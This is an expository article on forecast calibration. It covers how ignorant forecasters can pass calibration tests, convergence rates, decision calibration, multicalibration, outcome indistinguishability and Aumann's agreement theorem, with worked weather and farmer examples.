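In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) replace coin tosses with a method in which the forecaster announces a narrow range, such as 49% to 51%, and the judge uses whichever end is closer to the outcome. This small allowance lets her become calibrated with a fixed rule, and faster than she could by choosing at random.

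### Hart's proof

Hart's proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. If she knew how often her opponent showed heads, she could at least break even on average by always showing his more frequent side. She can also break even on average without knowing this, by tossing her coin. The theorem generalises this example. If a player has a reply to each of her opponent's random strategies that achieves a certain average score, then she has a single random strategy that achieves at least that score against all of them. The theorem requires a finite number of possible moves and allows both players to choose at random.

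In the forecasting game, the score is the expected calibration error after *T* days. The proof begins with a forecaster who knows the rainmaker's strategy, and therefore knows each morning the probability of rain given the past. She rounds that probability to the nearest of *N* allowed forecasts. With *N* = 10, the allowed forecasts are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

She makes two kinds of error:

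- Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2*N*), or 5 percentage points when *N* = 10.
- Chance makes the number of wet days differ from its expected value. For a forecast that she uses *n* times, the difference averages at most √*n*/2 days. The total over all *N* forecasts is largest when she uses each of them *T*/*N* times, and is then √(*NT*)/2 days.

Dividing the second error by *T* and adding the first gives

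expected calibration error ≤ 1/(2*N*) + ½√(*N*/*T*).

If *T* = *N*³, both terms are 1/(2*N*), so the error averages at most 1/*N*. For example, over 1,000 days with ten allowed forecasts, the forecaster might use each forecast 100 times. Chance then adds at most 5 percentage points on average to the 5 from rounding, for a total of at most 10.

So for every rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply with an average error of at most 1/*N*. The game has a finite number of days, two kinds of weather and *N* forecasts, so the minimax theorem applies, and it implies that one random strategy keeps her average error at or below 1/*N* against every rainmaker, including those she knows nothing about. This limit is 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and 1 point after a million.

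This shows that the strategy exists but not how to find it.

### An algorithm that uses only its own record

Foster published a method in 1999 that a forecaster could carry out with pencil and paper, and Carvajal (2009) simplified the proof in *Statistical Calibration*. The method divides the scale from 0% to 100% into *N* equal bands, and the forecaster announces the midpoint of one band each day. For each band, she records how many days she used it and how many of those days were wet.

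A band has an excess if it rained more often than the band's upper end, and the size of the excess is the number of surplus wet days. It has a deficit if it rained less often than the lower end, and the size of the deficit is the number of missing wet days. Each morning she does the following:

1. If any band has neither an excess nor a deficit, she announces its midpoint. An unused band qualifies.
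2. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring bands, the lower with an excess and the upper with a deficit. Such a pair always exists, because the lowest band cannot have a deficit and the highest cannot have an excess.
3. She chooses between their midpoints at random. The probability of the lower one is deficit/(excess + deficit), and the probability of the upper one is excess/(excess + deficit).

With two bands, the forecaster can say only 25% or 75%. Suppose she says 25% on day 1 and it rains. The lower band ends at 50%, so one day in it should have at most half a wet day, and the band now has an excess of 0.5. On day 2 she says 75% because the upper band is still unused. The day is dry, which gives the upper band a deficit of 0.5.

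On day 3, the excess and deficit are equal, so she tosses a coin to choose between 25% and 75%. The rainmaker has to choose without seeing the result, and chooses rain. If she forecasts 75%, the deficit falls to 0. If she forecasts 25%, the excess rises to 1, and her probability of giving the higher forecast on day 4 rises to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3.

We can see why this works by adding up the squares of all the excesses and deficits. On the morning of day 3 the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. After rain it becomes 1.25 or 0.25, depending on the coin, for an average of 0.75. The average would have been the same after a dry day.

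In general, rain increases the excess if she chose the lower band, and reduces the deficit by the same amount if she chose the upper one. A dry day has the opposite effects. Her probabilities make these effects on the sum cancel on average, except for a remainder of at most 1 a day. After *T* days, the sum therefore averages at most *T*. If the squares of *N* numbers add up to *T*, the numbers themselves add up to at most √(*NT*). Dividing by *T*, and allowing for the distance from the middle of a band to its edge, gives

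expected calibration error ≤ √(*N*/*T*) + 1/(2*N*).

With 10 bands and 10,000 days, the error averages at most about 8 percentage points. She can bring it as close to zero as she likes by using more bands and more days.

The forecaster never consults a barometer, and her method would work equally well for share prices or football results. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives an even simpler method based on the same idea of making today's error tend to offset earlier ones. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it corrects for past errors and doesn't predict anything.

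Foster and Hart also suggest that, because calibration is easy to achieve, we might be less surprised to see it in practice. By June 2019, the website FiveThirtyEight had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events in sport and politics, and 9% of them had happened. Foster and Hart do not think that such forecasters balance their errors on purpose.

### Stricter tests

The economist Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that many harder tests have the same weakness. Suppose a test uses only the forecasts and outcomes from a fixed number of days, and anyone who states the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could pass by stating the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know it also has a random strategy that passes about 95% of the time. An inspector can prevent this only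 by using a test that fails real experts more often.

Foster and Hart list two later generalisations of the minimax argument from 2008, one by Olszewski and Sandroni and the other by Eran Shmaya. Olszewski and Sandroni considered tests with no fixed end, which can reject a forecaster at any time. An ignorant forecaster can pass these too if the decision to reject her depends only on what she predicted for the data seen so far. They also found tests she cannot pass, but these require her to say in advance what she would predict after data that have not yet arrived. A statistical model can supply such predictions, but a forecaster who announces one number a day does not.

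Comparing two forecasters is more practical. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, and separately Feinberg and Stewart, proposed such tests in 2008. A comparison can distinguish forecaster A from the forecaster who always says 44%, even though both were perfectly calibrated over the same 100 days. If we multiply together the probabilities that each gave to what happened, A's product is about 2.4 million times as large. An ignorant forecaster cannot score as well as an informed one unless their forecasts are close. If neither forecaster knows anything, the comparison only shows which did less badly.

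Another reply is that passing a test without knowledge may take too much computation. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a test that is quick to run, but to pass it in all conditions, an ignorant forecaster would have to solve problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. An ignorant forecaster can still pass the ordinary calibration check, since Foster's method requires only simple arithmetic.

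An inspector can also check selected days separately, as Dawid suggested. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall. But to pass separate checks on odd and even days, she has to say nearly 100% on one set and nearly 0% on the other. In Dawid's example, a forecaster gives the probability of rain as (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *r* of the *n* days so far were wet. She passes the ordinary check whenever the frequency of rain settles down, but if wet days tend to cluster, she fails a check on the days that follow a wet day.

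Algorithms with no knowledge of weather can also pass these checks if someone gives them the list of groups, but only by learning whatever patterns the groups reveal. Passing therefore shows that the forecasts reflect those patterns, which are real information about the weather. It doesn't show whether the forecasts reflect patterns missing from the list.

The inspector could also require resolution. In Hart's lecture slides, Foster and Hart describe expertise as the ability to sort days as finely as possible into groups of similar days, and they point out that the methods that guarantee calibration ignore any expertise the forecaster has. No method can guarantee resolution, because if a fair coin decides whether it rains, nobody can separate the wet days from the dry ones in advance. High resolution over a long record is therefore much better evidence of knowledge than calibration is. But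 low resolution does not prove ignorance, since even the best possible forecaster of a fair coin would have none.

### How fast the error can fall

Researchers usually measure these methods by the total error, which is the expected calibration error multiplied by the number of days *T*. For Foster's method with *N* bands, the total is at most √(*NT*) + *T*/(2*N*). More bands increase the first term and reduce the second. This bound is smallest with about *T*^(1/3) bands, and it then grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3). Over a million days that is about 10,000, or an average of 1 percentage point a day, ignoring constant factors.

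For more than twenty years nobody knew whether a forecaster could do better than *T*^(2/3). *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan and colleagues, 2024) proved that she can, but did not say by how much. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first definite figure, *T*^0.662942288. Ignoring constants, this reduces the bound on the error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500, so the interest is mostly theoretical. The proof does not provide a practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives one that beats *T*^(2/3) by an unspecified amount, with a running time that grows roughly as *T*^3.5.

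These improvements rely on deliberately wrong forecasts. Suppose it has rained on fewer than 40% of the days when the forecaster said 40%, and she knows that tomorrow's chance is 60%. If she says 40% again, the higher chance of rain should bring the frequency for that forecast closer to 40%. Qiao and Valiant turned this into a board game in 2021. Each cell stands for a forecast value, and a plus or minus sign in it shows the direction of the remaining error. When one player points to a cell, the other may erase the minus signs to its left and the plus signs to its right before adding a new sign. Dagan and colleagues let players reuse emptied cells, and proved that a strategy that leaves few signs on the board also yields a forecaster with a small calibration error.

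An inspector can remove the benefit of such forecasts by checking the right groups of days. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) considers a forecaster who is told the true chance of rain every day, which moves repeatedly through a grid of values between 25% and 75%. The inspector checks her calibration separately on days when her forecast was well above the true chance, well below it, or close to it. Forecasts that are much too high can then no longer cancel forecasts that are much too low, and many of either kind produce a large error in their group. If her forecasts are nearly always close to the true chance, random errors accumulate in the third group. Whatever she does, the total error over *T* days in at least one group grows at least as fast as *T*^(2/3).

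Known algorithms achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors, so calibration within groups is strictly harder than ordinary calibration. The difference disappears if the number of groups is fixed and none depends on the forecast, as with summer and winter days, because the forecaster can run a separate copy of the best ordinary method for each combination of groups. But the difference returns if the number of groups may grow slowly with *T*, even when none depends on the forecast.

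| What the forecaster must keep small | Growth she can guarantee | Growth no method can beat |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected calibration error | *T*^0.6629 | *T*^0.5439 |
| Total error in the worst of three groups that depend on the forecast | *T*^(2/3), times logarithmic factors | *T*^(2/3) |
| Total distance to calibration | √*T* | √*T* |

The last row uses the distance to calibration, also added up over all *T* days. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a method from 2025 that keeps this total below 2√*T* + 1 without any randomness. Over 10,000 days that is 201, or about 2 percentage points a day. A rainmaker like Dawid's can keep the expected calibration error of a fixed rule above 0.5, but he cannot stop the forecaster from using a rule whose forecasts average only about 2 points from perfect calibration. Foster and Hart say that a fixed rule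 can also guarantee calibration by their own smoothed measure, which pools nearby forecasts, even if the weather reacts to each forecast.

Ji and Gu proved that √*T* is the best possible rate, using ideas partly developed by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Letting a fair coin decide the weather isn't enough to prove this. A forecaster who always says 50% will typically see a surplus or shortage of wet days that grows like √*T*, but Qiao and Zheng had shown in 2024 that she can almost eliminate this imbalance by adjusting her forecasts slightly.

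Ji and Gu therefore let the chance of rain depend on the imbalance, which is the number of wet days minus the sum of her forecasts. In a test of 10,000 days, a surplus of ten wet days raises the chance of rain to 57.5%, and to reduce the surplus she has to forecast more than that. After a shortage, the chance is below 50%, and she has to forecast less than that chance to reduce the shortage. Correcting the imbalance makes her high forecasts too high and her low forecasts too low, so she is still miscalibrated. If she instead lets the imbalance grow to about 33 days, the rainmaker makes it rain every day after a surplus, or never after a shortage, so the imbalance can never shrink.

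### Shading forecasts to tidy a record

Real forecasters can use the same trick on a small scale. Suppose a forecaster has said 70% on nine days and it has rained on seven of them. She is now certain that tomorrow will be dry. If she says 0%, her expected calibration error over the ten days will be 0.07. If she says 70%, it will have rained on seven of her ten 70% days, and her calibration error will be 0, although her Brier score for tomorrow will be worse (0.49 instead of 0).

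In his 1985 article *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, because by Dawid's theorem each is certain of her own calibration. In the short run, he argued, scoring a forecaster on calibration gives her an incentive to ignore some of what she knows and forecast the event's frequency over a larger, more predictable group of days.

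Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that the chance of rain is 20% on five days and 80% on another five. If she reports those probabilities, chance alone gives her an expected calibration error of about 0.131 on average. If she says 50% on all ten days, the average falls to about 0.095, because the days now form one large group instead of two small ones. She looks better calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to tell wetter days from drier ones, and her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25. Pooling days this way lowers the calibration error by less in longer records, because the chance errors shrink.

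Researchers have recently looked for measures of calibration that do not reward such behaviour. In 2024, Haghtalab, Qiao, Yang and Zhao proposed measuring calibration on a random half of the days, chosen after the forecasts are made, and averaging the result over all possible choices. A forecaster who makes her errors cancel over the whole record cannot make them cancel in every half of it.

Suppose a fair coin decides the weather for 10,000 days. An honest forecaster says 50% every day, and the number of wet days typically differs from the total she forecast by about 50. By adjusting her forecasts slightly, she could bring this difference close to zero. If only a random half of the days count, the typical difference is about 35 days for the honest forecaster and about 25 for one whose full record balances exactly. Adjusting the forecasts still helps, but much less. Haghtalab and her co-authors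 proved that under their measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is never more than a constant multiple of the lowest any forecaster could achieve.

In 2025, Hartline, Hu and Wu introduced a measure that removes the remaining incentive to misstate probabilities when forecasts are judged as a single batch. Its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. A daily forecaster has more opportunities to misstate them because she can respond to her record as it develops.

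## What a calibrated forecast gives the person who acts on it

A farmer decides each morning whether to cover a crop. Covering it costs 25, and rain on an uncovered crop costs 100. If the chance of rain is *p*, leaving the crop uncovered costs 100*p* on average, so covering it is cheaper when the chance is above 25%.

Suppose he follows forecaster B over her 100 days. On 50 of them she says 30%, so he covers the crop, although it rains on only 20% of those days. He pays 25 a day to avoid an average loss of 20, which wastes 250 over the 50 days. On the other 50 days he is right to cover it. His total cost is 2,500, the same as if he had ignored the forecasts and covered the crop every day. With forecaster A, who says 20% on the first 50 days, he would have paid 2,250.

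B's error hurts him only because his threshold of 25% lies between her forecast and the true frequency. If covering the crop cost 35, he would leave it uncovered at either 20% or 30%, and B would be as useful to him as A. A forecaster rarely knows her listeners' thresholds, so she can't tell which of her errors will cost them money.

### The guarantee

The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff if the stated probability is correct. Collina and colleagues prove that a listener who always chooses this action loses little if the forecaster is nearly calibrated. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the expected calibration error is at most ε, the listener's average payoff is at most 2ε less than any other rule that uses only the forecast would earn.

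To prove this, take the days with forecast *v*, and let *o* be the share of them that were wet. Write *u*(*a*, 1) for the payoff of action *a* if it rains and *u*(*a*, 0) for its payoff if it doesn't. If the forecast were true, the action would earn *v* *u*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *v*) *u*(*a*, 0) on average. It actually earns the same expression with *o* in place of *v*. The difference is

(*o* − *v*) × (*u*(*a*, 1) − *u*(*a*, 0)),

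which is at most |*o* − *v*|, because two payoffs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1.

Now compare the best response with any other action on these days:

1. The best response actually earns at least its promised payoff minus |*o* − *v*|.
2. Its promised payoff is at least as high as the other action's, by definition.
3. The other action's promised payoff is at least what it actually earns, minus |*o* − *v*|.

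The best response therefore falls short by at most 2|*o* − *v*|. The average of this bound over all forecast values, weighted by the number of days each value was forecast, is 2ε.

To apply this to the farmer, we divide each of his costs by 100 and subtract the result from 1. He earns 0.75 a day by following B, and the best rule that uses only her forecasts earns 0.775. The loss of 0.025 is well below the limit of 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. He can never lose more than ε in this kind of decision, because covering the crop costs 25 whatever the weather, and a wrong forecast misleads him only about the cost of leaving it uncovered.

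Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a person who acts on a forecast can lose twice its calibration error. If a forecaster says 50% every day in a place where it rains on 60% of days, the calibration error is 0.1. A listener who trusts the forecast, and who earns 1 for correctly predicting the next day's weather and 0 otherwise, has no reason to prefer either answer. He may therefore always say "dry" and be right 40% of the time. He would have been right 60% of the time by always saying "rain", so he loses 0.2 a day on average, twice the calibration error.

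The loss can also be far smaller. In another of their examples, the forecasts are spread evenly from 5% to 100%, and each is 5 percentage points too high. No decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses more than about 0.0026 a day. The loss is this small because, for any one threshold, only about one day in 19 has a forecast above it and a true frequency below it, and on those days the two actions are nearly equally good.

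Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that a forecaster must be perfectly calibrated if the best response to the forecasts is optimal for every possible decision. One decision is enough to show this, in which the listener names a number and loses the squared difference between it and the outcome. His best response is to repeat the forecast. The extra loss from doing so, compared with naming the best number for each forecast, is exactly the calibration error in Murphy's formula, which is zero only if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

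The guarantee compares the listener only with other people who hear the same forecasts. The forecaster who always says 44% satisfies it perfectly, and the farmer who trusts her covers his crop every day and pays 2,500. That is the best he can do with her forecasts, but he could pay less by using A's.

### A farmer who also looks at the sky

The proof assumes that the decision rule uses only the forecast. Such a rule must choose the same action on every day with the same forecast, so the frequency of rain across those days determines what it earns. A farmer with other information can choose different actions on those days.

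Suppose the farmer can see hills outside the range of A's instruments. On 10 of the 50 days when she says 20%, there are clouds over the hills in the morning, and it rains on 6 of those days. On the 40 days with clear hills, it rains on 4. A is still perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 10 of the 50 days. If the farmer trusts her, he leaves the crop uncovered on all 50 days and loses 1,000. If he covers it only on the cloudy mornings, he pays 250 for covering it and loses 400 to rain on the other days, a total of 650, so departing from A's forecast saves him 350.

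Researchers often write that calibration lets people treat predictions as correct. In a 2024 post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, Jessica Hullman points out that this assumes people know nothing else about the case. She thinks the claim borders on a tautology under that assumption. The assumption also conflicts with the usual reason for giving a model's predictions to an expert, which is that the expert may have information the model lacks. If doctors should just trust the model, a hospital could automate the decision.

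Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed that predictions can be calibrated on the model's own information and still not be enough for a better-informed person to find the best policy. The farmer's case is simple because he has a record of the hills. But a doctor who hears "20%" and thinks the patient looks unwell has to guess how much of her impression the model has already accounted for.

Hullman gives two further reasons for caution. Developers often check calibration before they deploy a model and only occasionally afterwards, so an expert may be the first to notice that conditions have changed. A doctor may also have to defend a particular decision in court, where an average over many patients is little help. Two calibrated models can give the same patient different risks, as the pressure and wind forecasters did for the same day. Hullman leaves open whether experts have useful extra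 information. If they don't, departing from the forecast will usually make their decisions worse.

### Calibration within groups

One remedy is to require calibration separately on mornings with clouds over the hills and on clear mornings. A would fail this check, because her 20% forecasts were 40 points too low on the cloudy mornings and 10 points too high on the clear ones. If she instead said 60% on cloudy mornings and 10% on clear ones, the farmer could no longer gain by looking at the hills himself, because the guarantee would hold within each group.

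*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls this multicalibration. Forecasts are multicalibrated for a list of groups if they are calibrated within every group on it. The groups may overlap, so one day can belong to "summer", "west wind" and "clouds over the hills". The original motivation was fairness. A lender could give everyone in a poor district the district's average chance of repaying a loan. Those predictions would be calibrated for the district but would hurt the residents who were likely to repay.

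A common way to measure the error is to calculate the expected calibration error within each group, multiply it by the group's share of all days, and take the largest result. If the clouds make no difference on A's other 50 days, those days add no error. The cloudy group then contributes 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 and the clear group contributes 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, so her error is 0.04. This weighting gives small groups little protection. If the permitted error is 0.05, the forecasts for a group that makes up 4% of the days can be wrong by any amount. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the error within each group directly, but their approach requires every group to be reasonably large.

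Their algorithm starts with any set of forecasts and looks for a group in which some forecast value is too high or too low. It shifts those forecasts to remove the gap, then searches again. Shifting a share *s* of the forecasts by a gap *d* lowers the Brier score by *sd*², so the process has to end. For A, the two corrections lower the score by 0.10 × 0.40² = 0.016 and 0.40 × 0.10² = 0.004, from 0.178 to 0.158. Ordinary recalibration could not have improved her score, but these corrections do because the groups add information about the weather.

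Gopalan and Hu describe a further benefit for people who weigh the same mistakes differently. If the list of groups is rich enough, a single set of multicalibrated forecasts can guide a large family of decisions, each about as well as the best rule from a chosen benchmark class. Researchers call this omniprediction.

### Calibration on the days that lead to each action

A farmer with one decision to make needs less than full calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration, which requires the losses people calculate from the forecasts to match the losses they actually suffer. For this farmer, it is enough that the average forecast equals the frequency of rain on the days when he covers the crop, and likewise on the days when he doesn't.

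In one example, the farmer leaves the crop uncovered on 40 days. The forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 20 of them, and it rains on 4. She gives a 20% chance on the other 20, and it rains on 2. Each forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by 10 percentage points, but over all 40 days the average forecast and the frequency are both 15%. The farmer therefore correctly expects to lose 600, while covering the crop on all 40 days would have cost 1,000.

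The same reasoning works for any action. If the forecasts are right on average over the days when he chose it, they also give the right average payoffs for that action and each alternative on those days. He chose the action each time because it looked best, so its average payoff was at least as high as he would have got from any single alternative on all of those days.

A neighbour who can cover his crop for 15 would do badly with these forecasts. He would cover it on the "20%" days, which were drier, and leave it uncovered on the others, at a total cost of 700. Doing the opposite would have cost 500. Decision calibration therefore protects only the decisions it has been checked for. It doesn't protect a farmer who also uses the hills, because Zhao and colleagues consider only rules that depend on the forecast alone.

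The main advantage of decision calibration is that it needs much less data than full calibration when there are many possible outcomes. The rainfall network described earlier divided probability among 12 classes of intensity. If it gave each probability in steps of 10 percentage points, it could make 352,716 different forecasts, and a full calibration check would need a group of days for each one. A listener choosing between two actions divides the days into only two groups, one for each action. Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed for decision calibration grow only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, while the data needed for full calibration generally grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

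One test of the method used images of skin lesions in seven categories and a hospital that had to choose whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied. Afterwards, the actual and predicted losses nearly matched. The method also helped with everyday images in 1,000 categories, though less.

*Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) applied the idea to a traditional simulation from the European weather centre and an AI model called ArchesWeatherGen. The two performed similarly on the usual checks of temperature forecasts. For decisions about protecting plants from frost, however, the AI model estimated costs better for plants that could survive lower temperatures, and its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive plants. For heat warnings, it did better at high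 temperatures, especially around the Mediterranean.

However, their measure can reward overconfidence, just as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome can. They compared expected and actual cost for each forecast separately and then averaged the absolute differences. With a correct 20% forecast, our farmer expects an uncovered crop to cost 20, but it costs either 0 or 100, so the average difference is 32. With a 0% forecast, the average difference would be only 20. Measuring the costs users actually paid avoids this problem. Those costs showed a similar pattern for frost and a weaker one for heat, so the choice of model probably does depend on the decision.

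### Calibration given another forecaster's prediction

The listener's information may be another forecast. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposed a test called cross-calibration, which compares each forecaster's predictions with outcomes separately for each prediction the others made. The pressure and wind forecasters both fail this test, because each one's forecasts were too low or too high depending on what the other said. A forecaster who saw both instruments and forecast the frequency of rain for each combination of readings would pass, because the other two forecasts would add no information to hers.

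Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. An ignorant forecaster can always pass the ordinary check, but when tested alongside an expert, will fail this test for all but a small set of possible weather patterns. Even without an expert present, several ignorant forecasters cannot all be sure of passing a similar test.

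In practice the test can take a very long time. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated an informed forecaster and a less informed one who each chose one of five probability ranges, giving 25 possible combinations. To pass, the informed forecaster needed the frequency of rain to fall within her stated range in every combination that occurred. She passed only 11% of the time after 10,000 forecasts and 85% after a million, or more than 2,700 years of daily forecasts. She often failed because some combinations were so rare that chance alone pushed their frequencies out of range. Weighting each combination by its number of days, as the expected calibration error does, makes the check much less sensitive to the rare ones.

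Cross-calibration can account for knowledge that nobody has recorded. If the farmer states his own probability each morning, we can check A's forecasts separately for each number he gives, without knowing what he saw in the sky. If she passes, he can't improve on her forecast by combining it with his own number. Later results on agreement use a condition called conversation calibration, which applies this idea to a dialogue.

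### Outcome indistinguishability

All these conditions compare the real world with an imaginary one in which the forecasts are the true probabilities. B says 30% on half of all days. It rains on 30% of those days in the imaginary world and 20% in the real one, so days on which she says 30% and it rains make up 15% of all days in the imaginary world and 10% in the real one. Gopalan and Hu prove that the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two worlds, for any event defined by the forecast and the outcome, equals the expected calibration error, which is 0.05 for B.

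Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turned the comparison into a general definition. An inspector has a list of tests and tries to tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the forecasts. The forecasts pass if no test on the list can tell them apart by more than a small margin. In the form that Collina and colleagues use, each test is a function *a* that gives every day a weight between −1 and 1, and the forecasts pass if

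| E[ *a*(*x*, *f*) × (*f* − *y*) ] | ≤ ε

for every test. Here *x* is what the inspector knows about the day, *f* is the forecast, and *y* is the outcome. In ordinary calibration, the weights depend only on the forecast. In multicalibration they also depend on the group, in decision calibration on the action the forecast leads to, and in cross-calibration on the other person's forecast.

Forecasts can pass every feasible test without being the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues imagine a world in which every outcome is already certain, half positive and half negative, but no feasible computation can tell which cases are which. A forecast of 50% for every case would pass every feasible test, although every true probability was 0 or 1.

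How demanding the condition is also depends on the inspector's access. Dwork and colleagues define four levels. At the first, the inspector sees only cases and outcomes. At the second, the inspector also sees the forecasts, which makes the condition essentially equivalent to multicalibration. At the third, the inspector can ask for a forecast for any case, and at the fourth, the inspector can read the program's code. The third and fourth levels are more demanding, and under plausible assumptions about computation, some of the programs that satisfy them must be impractically large. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk predictions should be able to query the program instead of seeing only its past predictions.

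### What the conditions cost in data

Ignoring constant factors, learning forecasts that pass a fixed list of tests takes roughly ln(number of tests)/ε² days, where ε is the permitted error. With 100 tests and a permitted error of 0.05, that is about 1,800 days. Doubling the number of tests adds about 280 days, while halving the permitted error quadruples the total.

Multicalibration needs more because it involves many more tests than groups. The forecasts may be too high at one value and too low at another, so the inspector needs a test for every combination of too high and too low across the values. With 20 forecast values, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, for each group. A smaller permitted error ε requires a finer scale of forecasts, with about 1/ε values. The logarithm of the number of tests therefore also grows like 1/ε, and the total becomes 1/ε³.

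*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can do substantially better. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Condition | Data needed | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 400 days |
| Decision calibration for one listener with a few actions | 1/ε² | 400 days |
| Multicalibration, short fixed list of groups | 1/ε² | 400 days |
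| Multicalibration, list that grows as ε shrinks | 1/ε³ | 8,000 days |

Ordinary calibration is easy to achieve because a forecaster can estimate the base rate and announce it every day. Calibration on a short, fixed list of groups is also easy in this sense, but it takes a fixed number of estimates, which can be large. Ten overlapping groups can divide the days into as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types, and the simplest method estimates the frequency of rain for each.

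More complicated forecasts need even more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) sorts forecast quantities by their number of levels, *k*, and proves that the data needed can grow at least as fast as 1/ε^(*k*+2), up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error. When ε is 0.05, each extra level multiplies this minimum by about 20.

### Why we cannot check every group

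Requiring calibration in every possible group of days would ensure that no listener could know something the forecasts had missed, but only a perfect forecaster could meet that requirement. A single day is also a group, and its frequency of rain is either 0% or 100%, so the forecaster would have to predict every day with certainty and always be right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody can learn such forecasts from a small sample.

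The formula for the amount of data leads to the same conclusion. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose a group from *n* days, and the logarithm of 2ⁿ is about 0.69*n*. With a permitted error of 0.05, the formula requires about 277*n* days, but there are only *n*. Adding days doesn't help, because the number of possible groups grows with them.

Someone therefore has to choose the groups, which is a milder form of the reference class problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest including every group that a computation of limited size could identify from the information available beforehand. In their example, a forecast made a year ahead gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her city's two sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's,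 but were given a much higher chance of rain. She is right, but nobody could have identified those two days a year earlier.

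## The older theory of agreement: two Bayesians with a common prior

The pressure and wind forecasters never gave the same number, although both were calibrated. Suppose they now talk to each other, and both know how often it rains under each combination of pressure and wind. Today the pressure is falling and the wind is from the east. The pressure forecaster says 70%. She says this only when the pressure is falling, so the wind forecaster can infer that it is falling, and he raises his forecast from 40% to 60%. He would have said 80% in a west wind, so she can infer that the wind is from the east, and she lowers her forecast to 60%.

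Each used the other's forecast as evidence about an instrument they couldn't see, rather than averaging the two forecasts, which would have given 55%. In a west wind, they would have started at 70% and 60% and both finished at 80%, higher than either first forecast, because each had a sign of rain that the other lacked.

Two forecasters have a common prior if they started from the same probabilities before seeing their separate evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two such forecasters must give an event the same probability once their probabilities for it are common knowledge, however different their evidence is.

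### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. For example, an announcement becomes common knowledge if two people hear it together and see each other hear it.

Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states of the world, which we can treat as four kinds of morning. Alice and Bob have different instruments, and neither can always tell which kind of morning it is.

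| Morning | Weather | Alice can tell it is | Alice's forecast | Bob can tell it is | Bob's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | 1 or 2 | 50% | 1, 2 or 3 | 33% |
| 2 | dry | 1 or 2 | 50% | 1, 2 or 3 | 33% |
| 3 | dry | 3 or 4 | 50% | 1, 2 or 3 | 33% |
| 4 | wet | 3 or 4 | 50% | 4 | 100% |

Suppose it is morning 1. Alice knows that Bob's forecast is 33%, because it is 33% on both mornings she considers possible. Bob knows that Alice's forecast is 50%, because it always is. They know each other's forecasts and still disagree. But Bob's forecast is not common knowledge, because he thinks it might be morning 3, when Alice would not know whether his forecast was 33% or 100%.

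Now they talk:

1. Bob says 33%. Alice already knew this, so she stays at 50%.
2. Alice says 50%. On morning 3, Bob's announcement would have ruled out morning 4 for her, and she would have said 0%. Bob can therefore rule out morning 3.
3. Only mornings 1 and 2 remain for Bob, so he says 50%.

Bob moved 17 percentage points after hearing a number he already knew. He learned something from it because Alice repeated it after hearing his.

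### Why the theorem holds

To find what is common knowledge, we start with the mornings Alice considers possible. We add every morning that Bob would consider possible on any of those, then every morning that Alice would consider possible on any of the new ones, and continue until there are none left to add. Before Alice and Bob talk, this set contains all four mornings. After they talk, it contains only mornings 1 and 2.

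Suppose Alice's forecast *p* and Bob's forecast *q* are common knowledge. Alice must then forecast *p* on every morning in the set. The set divides into groups of mornings that she can't tell apart, and the probability of rain is *p* in each group, so it is *p* for the whole set. The same argument with Bob's groups gives *q*. Since the set has only one probability of rain, *p* = *q*.

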